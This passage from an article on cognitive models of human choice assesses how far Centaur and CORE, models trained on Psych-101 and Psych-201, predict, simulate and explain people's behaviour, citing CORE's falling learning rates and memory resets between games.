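| Predicting choices | Low NLL on the kind of people and tasks of interest, compared with strong rivals | A good fit to familiar experiments, if the target is a new one |
| Standing in for participants | Complete simulated sessions that match people's effects and differences, in experiments outside the training data | Accurate one-step prediction |
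| Explaining choices | A stated mechanism that rules out some behaviour and correctly predicts the effect of interfering with it | Any fit to choices alone |

A black-box model can also help researchers find an explanation, even if it doesn't provide one itself. Scientific regret minimization, for example, doesn't require Centaur to work like a person, because the final theory has to explain people's choices without it. The data can help too. Binz and colleagues suggested in 2025 that researchers could train other kinds of model from scratch on Psych-101, and CORE does this with the larger Psych-201.

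CORE comes closer to an explanation than Centaur, although Binz and Schulz write that its "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". Because CORE's learning rates and forgetting factors are explicit quantities, Binz and Schulz could track them while it did 17 simulated experiments, each made up of several short games. Statistical models of learning give new evidence less weight as evidence accumulates, and CORE's learning rates likewise tended to fall. In the dimension with the clearest decline, out of 128, they fell during a game in 15 of the 17 experiments. CORE also retained information longer as a game went on, then forgot much faster when the next game began. This resembles a theory that people build up a picture of the current event and reset it when the next one begins.

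The clearest of the 128 dimensions is bound to look impressive. Learning rates fell on average in 89 of them, and memory was shorter at the start of a new game in 94, so the patterns were common but far from universal. CORE also showed these patterns while doing tasks by itself. Psychologists would have to check separately whether people's learning rates change in the same way, but CORE gives them a specific prediction to test.

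Experiments that interfere with a supposed mechanism are a stronger test of an explanation than a good fit. Da Pelo and colleagues mention one such experiment, in which people doing the two-step task rely less on model-based learning when their working memory is overloaded. A theory in which planning uses a limited memory predicts this in advance. Centaur receives the whole session as input and has no such memory limit, so it could predict the result only if it had learned from similar experiments or descriptions of them.
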